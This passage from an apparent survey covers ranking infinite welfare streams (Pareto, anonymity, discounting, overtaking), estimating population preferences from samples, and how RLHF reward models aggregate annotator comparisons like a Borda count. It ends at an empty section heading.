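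## Countably infinite populations and welfare totals that diverge

A continuum suits a huge population at a single time. For an unending future, economists usually number the generations 1, 2, 3, … and record how well each one fares in an infinite utility stream, such as (1, 1, 1, …). McCarthy and colleagues explain that this model treats whole generations as the individuals whose interests society has to combine. Philosophers have a further reason to study infinite populations, since some mainstream cosmological theories suggest an infinite universe with infinitely many inhabited planets (Ord 2025, *Evaluating the Infinite*).

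Humanity may well have a last generation, but Ord points out that the expected length of its future can still be infinite. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant. A risk of 1% gives an expected future of about 100 years, and 0.1% gives about 1,000. If every risk between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the expected length is infinite, because the smallest risks contribute so much to it.

Total welfare cannot rank two infinite streams that both add up to infinity. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) have the same infinite total, although every generation is better off in the second. *Infinite ethics* (Bostrom, 2016) describes how this seems to imply that, in an infinite universe, neither curing a disease nor starting a war would change the value of the world. Anything we do affects only a finite amount of good or bad, and adding a finite amount to an infinite one leaves it unchanged.

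### Pareto against full anonymity

One way to try to rank infinite worlds without adding up welfare is to use only the Pareto condition and anonymity. Suppose world A has one person for each integer. Everyone up to and including person 0 has welfare 1, and everyone else has 0. World B is the same except that person 1 also has welfare 1.

- Person 1 is better off in B and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto ranks B above A.
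- If everyone in A passes their welfare on to the person with the next higher number, the result is B. The two worlds are rearrangements of each other, so full anonymity makes them equally good.

No ranking can therefore satisfy both conditions, even if it leaves many other pairs of worlds unranked.

Even a weaker Pareto condition can conflict with indifference to rearrangements. Suppose person n has welfare n, for every integer n. If everyone receives the welfare of the person with the next higher number, each person gains one unit, although the welfare levels have only been rearranged. A rearrangement can also benefit everyone when welfare has to stay between 0 and 1, for example with the levels …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. In Ord's version with generations, taking one unit from every generation in (1, 2, 3, …) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, …). We get the same stream by putting a neutral period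 in front of the original one, a seemingly harmless delay.

Askell (2018) argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that any ranking of infinite worlds should respect Pareto. In the example, rejecting Pareto means ignoring a benefit to person 1 that harms no one. Much of the economic literature also keeps some form of Pareto and instead weakens anonymity to finite anonymity. The proof then fails, because turning A into B means moving infinitely many people.

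### What finite anonymity allows

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking of welfare streams can satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Continuity here counts two streams as close if every generation has nearly the same welfare in both.

To see why, suppose that in a stream x generation 1 has welfare 1 and the later generations have, in some order, every fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. Now suppose the thousand generations at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999 each gain 0.001, while generation 1 drops from 1 to 0. This only rearranges 1,001 welfare levels, so the new stream is as good as x. Let y be the stream in which generation 1 drops to 0 and nobody gains. Each generation's welfare in the new stream is within 0.001 of its welfare in y, and using more, smaller steps makes this gap as small as we like. Continuity then requires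 y to be at least as good as x, which violates strong Pareto.

Continuity is the natural condition to blame here. Under continuity, a thousand gains of 0.001 count as negligible because each one is tiny, but a utilitarian would say that they add up to a full unit.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking does exist if continuity is not required. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches the argument. The argument starts by ranking one stream above another if, after we rearrange finitely many of its entries, it is at least as good for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). A general lemma that depends on the axiom of choice then fills in the missing comparisons without changing the others.

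In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical welfare function can represent such a ranking, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. To prove this, they list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each generation. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generations with fractions below r have welfare 1 and the others have 0. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1.

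- By strong Pareto, x⁺(r) has a higher value than x(r), so the two values are the ends of an interval.
- If s is greater than r, infinitely many generations have welfare 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). By finite anonymity, we may assume that the extra generation in x⁺(r) is one of them. Then x(s) is still better for infinitely many generations and worse for none, so it has a higher value than x⁺(r). The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for r.
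- Every real number r thus has an interval of its own, and each interval contains a fraction. But we can list all the fractions, and we can't list all the real numbers, so this is impossible.

A numerical welfare function becomes possible again under a weaker Pareto condition. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) count a change as an improvement only if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They prove that a numerical function can then satisfy finite anonymity exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no chain ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. The whole numbers from 1 upwards meet this condition, but the interval from 0 to 1 does not, because it contains the chain of fractions used above.

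One welfare function compares infinite sequences of generations, each at welfare level 1, 2, 3, and so on. It first compares the number of generations at level 1, and fewer is better. If there is a tie, it compares the number at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level with infinitely many generations. It even satisfies full anonymity. But it ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 100, 100, …), and it ranks (1, 2, 1, 2, …) no higher than (1, 1, 1, …).

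### Rankings that nobody can describe

Svensson's proof does not describe his ranking, and Zame shows that this is unavoidable. In the simplest version of his argument, a fair coin gives each generation a welfare of 0 or 1. Suppose that a complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto and is measurable, so that we can assign a probability to one random stream being better than another.

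By a standard theorem, events that finite rearrangements cannot affect have probability 0 or 1. The probability that the first of two random streams is better is therefore 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the second stream is just as likely to be better, so almost all pairs of streams are tied. Reversing generation 1's coin produces a stream as random as the original, so typically both tie with the same third stream, and therefore with each other. But they differ only in generation 1's welfare, so strong Pareto ranks one above the other.

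Such a ranking is therefore never measurable. Results in set theory then imply that nobody can write a definition and prove, even with the axiom of choice, that it describes such a ranking.

Zame also claimed, incorrectly, that every such ranking, measurable or not, is indifferent between almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, slightly modifying Svensson's argument to obtain a ranking with almost no ties. Zame's other theorems still hold, because the faulty step is valid for measurable rankings and he uses that step only for those in proving them.

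Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2010). His proof also works for welfare levels of 0 and 1, and it needs Pareto only when infinitely many generations gain. Lauwers cites Hermann Weyl's remark that a nonconstructive existence proof announces a treasure without revealing where it is, and adds that nobody will ever find such an ordering, which he considers certain.

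Any rule we can state explicitly must therefore violate finite anonymity, weaken Pareto or leave some streams unranked. The table shows how four well-known rules compare three pairs of streams.

| Rule | (2, 1, 1, 1, …) against (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | (0, 3, 0, 3, …) against (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 1% | First is better | First is better | First is better |
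| Overtaking | First is better | First is better | No ranking |
| Limiting average | Tie | First is better | Tie |
| Dominance in the tail | First is better | No ranking | No ranking |

### Discounting

The most common rule multiplies the welfare of generation t by δ^(t−1), where δ is slightly less than 1, and adds up the results. With δ = 0.99, the stream (1, 1, 1, …) is worth 100 and (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 200. As long as welfare is bounded, every stream has a finite value, and any gain to any generation raises that value.

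Discounting future welfare violates finite anonymity, since moving a benefit to an earlier generation then counts as making society better off. Nakamura points out in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) that a 1% discount per period reduces welfare 100 periods from now to about 37% of its actual value. After 1,000 periods, it takes more than 23,000 units to match one unit today. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that such discounting "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

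Discounting for the risk of extinction is easier to defend, because it reflects the chance that a generation will never exist rather than a lower regard for its members. But if we are unsure how large that risk is, expected welfare can be infinite again, as in Ord's example.

Discounting also fails when welfare grows quickly enough. The essay *On infinite ethics* describes utilities that double at each step while the discount factor halves, so the discounted total is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and diverges. If everyone had a million times as much welfare, the total would still be infinite, so the rule could not rank the better world higher.

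### Overtaking

The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total is ahead from some generation on. For example, (1, 2, 2, 2, …) starts two units behind (3, 1, 1, 1, …), draws level at generation 3 and leads from generation 4 on. The criterion satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, but it leaves a pair unranked if neither total stays ahead. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no numerical welfare function preserves the criterion's ranking.

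Ord avoids this limit by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal values. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) has the infinite value ω, (2, 2, 2, …) has 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, …) has ω − 1. Mathematicians construct these numbers using a free ultrafilter, and some comparisons depend on which one they choose. The total 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd numbers and negative otherwise. Ord treats such cases as indeterminate. One stream is better than another under every free ultrafilter exactly when it is better under the overtaking criterion.

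A tiny chance of giving every generation an extra unit of welfare then outweighs any finite benefit, as with the infinitesimal weights described earlier. Bostrom lists "fanaticism" among the side effects of attempts to repair the theory.

The main objection to overtaking is that it depends on the order we count people in. In the table, (0, 3, 0, 3, …) beats (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Suppose we list the same people so that three of those with 0 come before each person with 3. The first stream becomes (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, …), and its running total is always behind that of (1, 1, 1, 1, …), although nobody's welfare has changed in either world. Unlike successive generations, people scattered across an infinite universe have no natural order. Ord's method for infinite space has a similar problem, because it needs a central point to count from.

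### Limiting averages

Another rule takes the average welfare of the first T generations and lets T grow:

W = lim (1/T)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T).

The long-run average is 1.5 for (0, 3, 0, 3, …) and 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1, …). Nakamura shows that, when this average exists, it equals the limit of the discounted sum of welfare multiplied by 1 − δ, as δ approaches 1. The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to 1. The average is continuous and treats generations equally, but it is guaranteed to rise only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount.

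The drawback of using the average is that the welfare of any finite number of generations doesn't affect it. If the first million generations are at −100 and all later ones are at 1, the average is 1, the same as if every generation were at 1. Bostrom's worry therefore remains, because an act that affects only finitely many people cannot change the average.

Some streams have no limiting average, just as some groups have no density. Nakamura extends the rule to all bounded streams, but the axioms set only upper and lower bounds on the value of a stream with no limiting average.

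In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato (2023) argues that averages over space and time are the best way to evaluate an infinite population. Pivato's reason is that if there are infinitely many people either way, it no longer makes sense to trade off the number of people against their quality of life. This is a reasonable case for using averages to compare whole universes, but it gives no guidance on most of the choices people face.

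### Leaving worlds unranked

The most cautious response is to rank only the pairs of streams that we can compare without relying on a particular order. Basu and Mitra proposed such a rule in 2007, which appears in the table as dominance in the tail. Under this rule, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some generation onwards, nobody is worse off in it, and the total up to that point is at least as high. The rule ranks (0, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, 1, …), but does not rank two streams when each is better for infinitely many generations.

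According to *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), Basu and Mitra argued that their rule gives the right results even though it leaves more pairs unranked than overtaking does. Their rule is also the least decisive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a condition about comparing gains and losses. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* discusses several such "core" rankings, which any ranking with the desired properties must agree with.

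Askell shows that Pareto, transitivity and two further axioms together imply that infinite worlds are very often incomparable. Under the two further axioms, only the pattern of welfare matters, not who the people are.

Suppose the population is divided into four infinite groups. In world X, groups 1 and 2 have welfare 1 and the others have 0. In world Y, groups 1 and 3 have welfare 1 and the others have 0. Let X⁺ be the same as X except that one person in group 4 also has welfare 1. Now suppose that X is at least as good as Y. Comparing Y with X⁺ is like comparing X with Y, since each comparison has infinitely many people with welfare 1 in both worlds, in only the first, in only the second, and in neither. So Y must be at least as good as X⁺, and by transitivity X must be at least as good as X⁺. But by Pareto, X⁺ is better than X, so X cannot be at least as good as Y. The same argument with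 X and Y swapped shows that Y cannot be at least as good as X, so the two worlds are incomparable.

*Share the Sugar* (2024) presents a general argument against incomparability, based on two principles about lotteries. One is that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The other is that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The four groups show how these principles can conflict:

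| | Heads: who has welfare 1 | Tails: who has welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | Groups 1 and 2 | Groups 3 and 4 |
| Lottery M | Groups 1 and 3, and Ann from group 4 | Groups 2 and 4 |

Ann does well for certain under M but has only an even chance of doing well under L. Everyone else has an even chance under both, so M should be better. But by the reasoning about X and Y, each outcome of M is incomparable with each outcome of L, so M cannot be better. Anyone who accepts that these outcomes are incomparable has to reject one of the two principles.

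### Why a continuum avoids divergence

In a continuum population with total weight 1, total welfare equals average welfare. If everyone's welfare is between 0 and 10, so is the total. Without a bound, the total can be infinite. For example, if person i has welfare 1/i, the integral from 0 to 1 is infinite.

The conflict between Pareto and anonymity also disappears if we apply Pareto only to groups of positive weight and anonymity only to rearrangements that preserve weight. Such a rearrangement never changes the integral, but a gain to a group of positive weight always raises it if nobody loses, so the rearrangement can't produce such a gain.

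However, the continuum cannot represent what made the infinite list difficult. If the people numbered by the integers are points in a continuum, together they form a null set. Worlds A and B then tie, because person 1's gain does not affect the comparison.

An endless sequence of generations cannot share a total weight of 1 equally. We could give the generations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but that would discount each generation by 50% relative to the one before.

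## Learning a population's preferences from a sample

The rules and welfare functions discussed above require everyone's preferences as input. With a population of millions, someone usually has to estimate those preferences by asking a few thousand people. The population is then an unknown distribution over preference types, and the aim is to learn enough about it to make a collective choice.

### How many people to ask

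Suppose a share p of the population prefers a to b, and we ask m people, each chosen at random. On average, the share of the sample that prefers a equals p. The variance of this sample share is p(1 − p)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows for randomly drawn annotators, and does not depend on the size of the population.

Neither does an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. The chance that the sample share misses p by at least ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). To keep this chance below δ, we need

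m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε is 0.03 and δ is 0.05, so the required number of random answers, m, is 3.689/0.0018, or about 2,050. This is enough for a city, 8 billion people or a continuum. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it covers every possible p. The usual normal approximation gives about 1,070.

The required sample grows slowly with the number of shares being estimated. The chance that at least one of k estimates is off by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, so we can replace δ with δ/k. This gives m ≥ ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²), which for a million shares is about 9,725. A million times as many questions therefore need less than five times as many people. But each of those people has to answer all million questions. With a fresh sample for every question, the total is still almost 10 billion answers.

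Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, study how many randomly sampled votes are needed to identify the winner of an election, given a minimum margin of victory. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) notes that a sample large enough for one electorate is also large enough for any larger one with the same percentage margin. If the candidate with the most first places wins, the number of candidates doesn't affect the required sample size either. A narrow margin, however, requires a very large sample. To establish that a candidate with 50.1% of the vote is ahead of a single rival, the error must be below 0.1 points, which requires about 1.8 million votes by Hoeffding's formula.

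Some aggregation rules cannot be applied to a sample. Under a rule like Fishburn's, the decisive group can be less than a millionth of the population, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none of its members. Anonymous samples suit only rules that depend on the share of people who hold each preference.

### A few answers on many issues

Legislatures and AI developers face far more issues than they can ask anyone about. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by sampling pairs of a person and an issue. More important issues are more likely to be sampled, and each sampled person ranks the possible outcomes of the issue in their pair. The collective decision must cover every issue, including those that nobody in the sample ranked, and it must come from a limited set. For a legislature, this set might contain every combination of decisions that a body of law could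 implement, while for an AI developer it contains the ways a model can be trained to behave.

If every issue is a yes-or-no question, we can score a decision by the chance that a random person agrees with it on a random issue. Choosing the decision that scores best on a sample risks overfitting. Suppose the population is evenly split on each of 100 issues, and we ask one person about each. A decision that copies their answers agrees with 100% of the sample but only 50% of the population.

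The risk depends on how flexible the set of permitted decisions is. Statisticians measure this by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of issues on which the permitted decisions include every combination of yes and no. If there are 100 issues and every combination is allowed, the VC dimension is 100. Now suppose a decision is a parks budget, and there is one issue for every possible amount, which is whether the budget should exceed it. Either answer is possible on any one issue, but no two issues allow every combination, because a budget that exceeds 20 million also exceeds 10 million. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many issues.

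Qiu applies a standard theorem from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted decision's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population, provided that the number of sampled pairs is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where V is the VC dimension and c is a constant. The number of people and the number of issues do not appear. Since Qiu does not specify c, the formula shows how the sample must grow rather than how large it must be. For a short list of decisions we can use Hoeffding's formula instead. If voters are choosing among 1,000 party manifestos, each manifesto's score is a share, and about 5,900 person–issue pairs estimate all of them to within 3 points.

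Majority vote in this setting means choosing the permitted decision that agrees with the most sampled answers. Qiu shows that the share of the population this decision agrees with is within 2ε of the best possible. If ε is 0.03 and the best decision agrees with 70% of the population, it agrees with at least 67% of the sample. The chosen decision does at least as well in the sample, so it agrees with at least 64% of the population. Qiu calls this share utility, but it counts only agreement, so a decision that slightly pleases 60% of people and badly hurts the other 40% still scores 60%.

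Limiting the permitted decisions also complicates the Pareto condition. For example, everyone might want lower taxes and higher spending, even though every permitted budget must balance. Qiu therefore applies the condition only to pairs of permitted decisions that differ on a single issue. If everyone agrees on that issue, the rule must almost never choose the decision that everyone likes less.

### Arrow's theorem with a sample

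Sampling does not remove Arrow's problem when issues have three or more outcomes. Qiu restates the weak Pareto and independence conditions so that they hold with a probability that quickly approaches one as the sample grows. A ban on dictators is unnecessary because the sample does not record identities and groups of equal size are interchangeable. Qiu adds a condition called convergence, which requires the rule to settle on one ranking of two outcomes unless the population is split exactly evenly between them. This excludes methods such as random dictatorship, which remains unpredictable however many people take part.

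If every combination of rankings is a permitted decision, no rule based on samples satisfies all three conditions. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups whose members all agree. No pair of outcomes can then be tied, so with a large enough sample the rule almost always gives the same result for any given set of group rankings. The rule then works as an ordinary aggregation rule with the groups as voters, so by Arrow's theorem one group must be a dictator. But the rule treats groups of equal size alike, so no group can be a dictator. A Condorcet cycle illustrates the problem, since a larger sample only makes us more certain that the cycle exists.

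Limiting the permitted decisions can help, but a second theorem describes when it does not. Suppose we draw an arrow from outcome u to outcome v if swapping them to put u above v always turns a permitted decision into another permitted decision. If the arrows for some issue form a loop through at least three outcomes, the impossibility remains. In effect, society can then rank those outcomes in any order.

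Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants. Ann stole $5,000 and Ben stole $50,000, so the jury considers it unfair to punish Ann more harshly than Ben. Replacing a harsher recommendation for Ann with a milder one never violates this constraint, but the reverse might. The arrows for Ann so run only from milder to harsher outcomes and form no loop. But if the jury also ranks the outcomes for an unrelated defendant, and any ranking is allowed, the impossibility result applies again.

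For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs a set of permitted decisions with at least those arrows and a rule that meets the conditions. Whether every set without a loop has such a rule remains an open question. The conditions are easier to meet here because independence and convergence apply only to pairs of outcomes with arrows in both directions.

### One answer per person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one yes-or-no answer per person is enough to learn average utility if utilities have a simple structure.

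In their model, each option has a number of features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each person's weights form an arrow of length 1. With two features, this is the town described earlier, where north means more spending on parks and east means more on libraries, and each person's arrow points in the direction they want to move the budget. Moving it one unit in that direction gives them a utility of 1, moving it one unit at right angles gives them 0, and moving it one unit in the opposite direction gives them −1. When people compare two budgets, their answer depends only on the direction from one to the other. A question therefore amounts to asking whether someone would like to move the budget in a certain direction, and they say yes if it is within 90 degrees of their own.

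If we asked Ann about every direction, those she accepted would form a half circle centred on her own, so their average would point in her direction. Suppose we record the direction of the question when someone says yes and zero when they say no. With two features, Ann's average record is her arrow divided by π. The same is true for everyone else, so the population's average record is its average arrow divided by π. We can therefore ask each person one random question, average the records and multiply by π. As the sample grows, the result approaches the population's average arrow.

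For example, suppose 60% of the town want to go north and 40% want to go east:

| Direction of the question | Who says yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between west and north | Those who want to go north | 60% |
| Between north and east | Everyone | 100% |
| Between east and south | Those who want to go east | 40% |
| Between south and west | Nobody | 0% |

Multiplying each direction by its share, averaging around the circle and multiplying by π gives an arrow of 0.6 north and 0.4 east. Moving the budget one unit north therefore adds 0.6 to average utility, and moving it one unit east adds 0.4. As before, the best direction is about 34 degrees east of north.

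The number of people who must be sampled grows in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the average arrow. It does not depend on the size of the population or the number of options.

### Two answers per person

One answer from each person does not reveal how utility is spread around the average. Suppose half the people in one town want to go north and half south, while in another town half want to go east and half west. Directions vary by a few degrees within each group, and everyone is matched with somebody who wants exactly the opposite. Whatever direction we ask about, one member of each pair says yes and the other says no, so half of the answers are yes in both towns, however many people we ask.

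Average utility is also the same in the two towns, since every move averages zero. But moving the budget one unit north gives half of the first town a utility of about 1 and the other half about −1, while hardly anyone in the second town cares. Someone who dislikes inequality would therefore want to know which town they are in. Someone who could offer two versions of a service and let people choose would also want to know, because the first town would want a northern and a southern version and the second an eastern and a western one.

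Asking each person two questions tells the towns apart:

| Answers to "north-east?" and "south-east?" | North–south town | East–west town |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0% | 50% |
| Yes, then no | 50% | 0% |
| No, then yes | 50% | 0% |
| No to both | 0% | 50% |

Each question on its own still splits both towns evenly.

Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person identify the entire distribution of arrows. From one answer per person, we can learn how many more people hold each direction than the opposite one, but not how many hold either. To measure the spread, we also need averages of squares, such as the average square of how far north people's arrows point. Each answer gives a very noisy estimate of how far north that person's arrow points. If we multiply two independent estimates for the same person, the noise cancels out on average, whereas squaring a single estimate would square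 its noise too. A similar product gives every other statistic that single answers leave out, so a third question is unnecessary in principle.

In practice, asking each person more questions can help a great deal. For estimating averages of fourth powers, Ge and colleagues give an upper bound on the sample size needed that grows like d² with four questions per person and like (d + 1)¹⁴ with two, where d is the number of features. With ten features, these factors are 100 and about 380 trillion, though better methods may need far fewer people. Two questions per person are already efficient for estimating averages and variances.

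Two answers help us estimate the spread of preferences only if we know that they came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that the comparisons used to train AI models typically don't include annotator identifiers. This information is therefore missing when RLHF fits a reward model, which is a scoring function, to such comparisons.

Other kinds of questions also work. If we ask whether someone would gain at least 0.9 from moving one unit north, almost half the people in the north–south town say yes and nobody in the east–west town does. Ge and colleagues prove that one such question per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) finds something similar when utilities are normally distributed. If three options have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair,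 even if two of the options are near-copies that the same people like. Asking people for the best of the three reveals the copies, because about half of them pick the third option. Only one in three would pick it if people's utilities for the three options were independent and equally variable.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per person cannot show whether an evenly split population is indifferent or divided between strong opposing views. They suggest that response times may provide some of the missing information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly examines whether disagreement in two-way choices reflects lasting differences between people or answers that the two options don't allow.

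### Where the common unit comes from

Choices do not reveal a common unit of utility. The model supplies one by giving every arrow the same length, which is why choices can reveal an average. Suppose the 40% who want to go east care three times as much as the others, so their arrows have length 3. Everyone gives the same answers as before, but the average arrow is now 0.6 north and 1.2 east, so the best direction is about 63 degrees east of north instead of 34.

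In economics, *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) also sets the length of each person's vector of weights to 1. This is harmless for explaining choices, because the length never affects a choice. But when we add up utilities, it means that everyone has equally much at stake. Ge and colleagues justify setting the lengths to 1 by noting that rankings do not depend on the scale of utility. That explains why people's answers cannot reveal the lengths, but not why the lengths should be equal.

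The assumption also depends on how we measure the features. If one unit is a million in either direction, each supporter of libraries gains 1 from an extra million for libraries. If we instead measure library spending in half-millions and still give every arrow length 1, each supporter gains 1 from half a million and 2 from a million, so the change of unit doubles their influence.

Inconsistent answers can give some evidence of stakes, because people make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, someone who gains x from option a chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This also assumes a common unit, since anyone who chooses a 73% of the time is counted as gaining 1. Even with this assumption, the results can be misleading if each person answers one question once. If 75% of people gain 1 from a and 25% lose 4, about 55% of answers favour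 a, although a lowers average utility by 0.25. The same share would favour a if everyone gained 0.21 from it.

Ge and colleagues can still find the average when answers are noisy, because they ask questions in every direction and each person's answers depend on a single vector of length 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such restrictions, anonymous answers are not enough to determine average utility.

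Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person would have to repeat the same comparison instead. They assume a Bradley–Terry model with a known common unit but no link between different people's utilities. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options, a number of repetitions proportional to ln(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient. Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore only doubles the number. A simpler method, which estimates each person's gain within the permitted range and averages the results, needs a number proportional to 1/Δ² because it can only underestimate the gain of people already at the top of the range.

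These results treat repeated answers as independent, which is doubtful if people remember their earlier answers. Existing data also contain few repetitions. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two AI models. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Questions, utilities and samples

The method for finding the average arrow needs questions in every direction. If the council asks only about increases in spending, it covers only the directions between north and east. In the town where 60% want to go north and 40% want to go east, everyone says yes to all of these questions. They would also say yes if the percentages were reversed, so the council can't tell from the answers which budget to increase more. For a language model, the researcher has to find pairs of responses that differ in each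 relevant way. Ge and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem and leave open what one can learn from a restricted set of questions.

Knowing something about people's preferences in advance can replace the second question. Gautier and Kitamura show that one answer from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution if all the arrows lie in one half of the space, so that no two people want opposite things. This condition holds in a town where nobody wants cuts, and it is reasonable in many markets because everyone prefers a lower price. Even then, small errors in the estimated shares can cause large errors in the estimated distribution.

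Linear utilities rule out a favourite budget in the middle, since more of a good thing is always better. Adding features sometimes fixes this. Suppose someone's ideal budget is t and their utility from a budget x is −(x − t)². This equals 2tx − x² plus a constant, which is a weighted sum of the features x and x². However, the vector of weights (2t, −1) is longer the further t is from zero, so scaling every vector to length 1 gives less influence to people whose ideal budgets are far from zero.

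All these methods also assume that the people who answer are a random sample of the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer a, but they are half as likely to answer as those who prefer b. The expected share of answers for a is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to 43%, not to 60%.

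## How language models trained on comparisons aggregate preferences

Developers of language models collect the same kind of data that the methods above use, mostly yes-or-no comparisons, but few of them set out to estimate average utility. They usually use RLHF, which gives each response a single score and trains the model to produce responses that score highly.

RLHF starts with annotators, who see a prompt and two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This is a function r that gives each response a score, called its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, the share of people who prefer response y to response z should be

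σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely.

Next, the developer trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is small, slight differences in reward therefore become large differences in behaviour.

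Halpern and colleagues point out that if annotators want different things, fitting one reward to all of them amounts to applying a rule for aggregating their preferences. Engineers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise around a correct answer instead.

### The reward model as a Borda count

To find out which rule it is, suppose that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses is equally common, and that each response can have any reward. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The fitted rewards minimise the loss

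−Σ P(y, z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair. If we raise r(y) slightly, each rival z changes the loss at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum these rates add up to zero, so for every response y

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums run over y's rivals. Divided by the number of rivals, the right side is y's Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins against a random alternative. The left side is the share that the fitted rewards predict.

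If we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, both sides gain one half, and the left side becomes the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses. This sum depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments. If some responses appear in more comparisons than others, the theorem still holds, but the random rival is more likely to be one of those responses.

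Suppose 60% of people rank three responses abc and 40% rank them bca.

| Response | Share of wins against the other two | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% against b, 60% against c | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 40% against a, 100% against c | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| c | 40% against a, 0% against b | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Response a beats both b and c with 60% of the vote, but b has the highest fitted reward. The fitted rewards predict the wrong vote share for every pair. They predict that 42% of people prefer a to b and 78% prefer a to c, but these average to 60%, which is a's actual average share.

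The result depends on c, although hardly anyone would want c chosen. If annotators compared only a and b, a would have the higher reward, so RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Favouring b is not obviously bad, since everyone ranks b first or second and 40% rank a last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, and they cite the classic complaint that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones.

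Training can then make the model produce b almost every time, even though b's lead is small. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, the trained model produces b 51% of the time with λ = 1 and about 95% of the time with λ = 0.1.

Processing the annotators' answers before training the reward model can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, a wins both of its contests and comes first.

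### Near-duplicate responses

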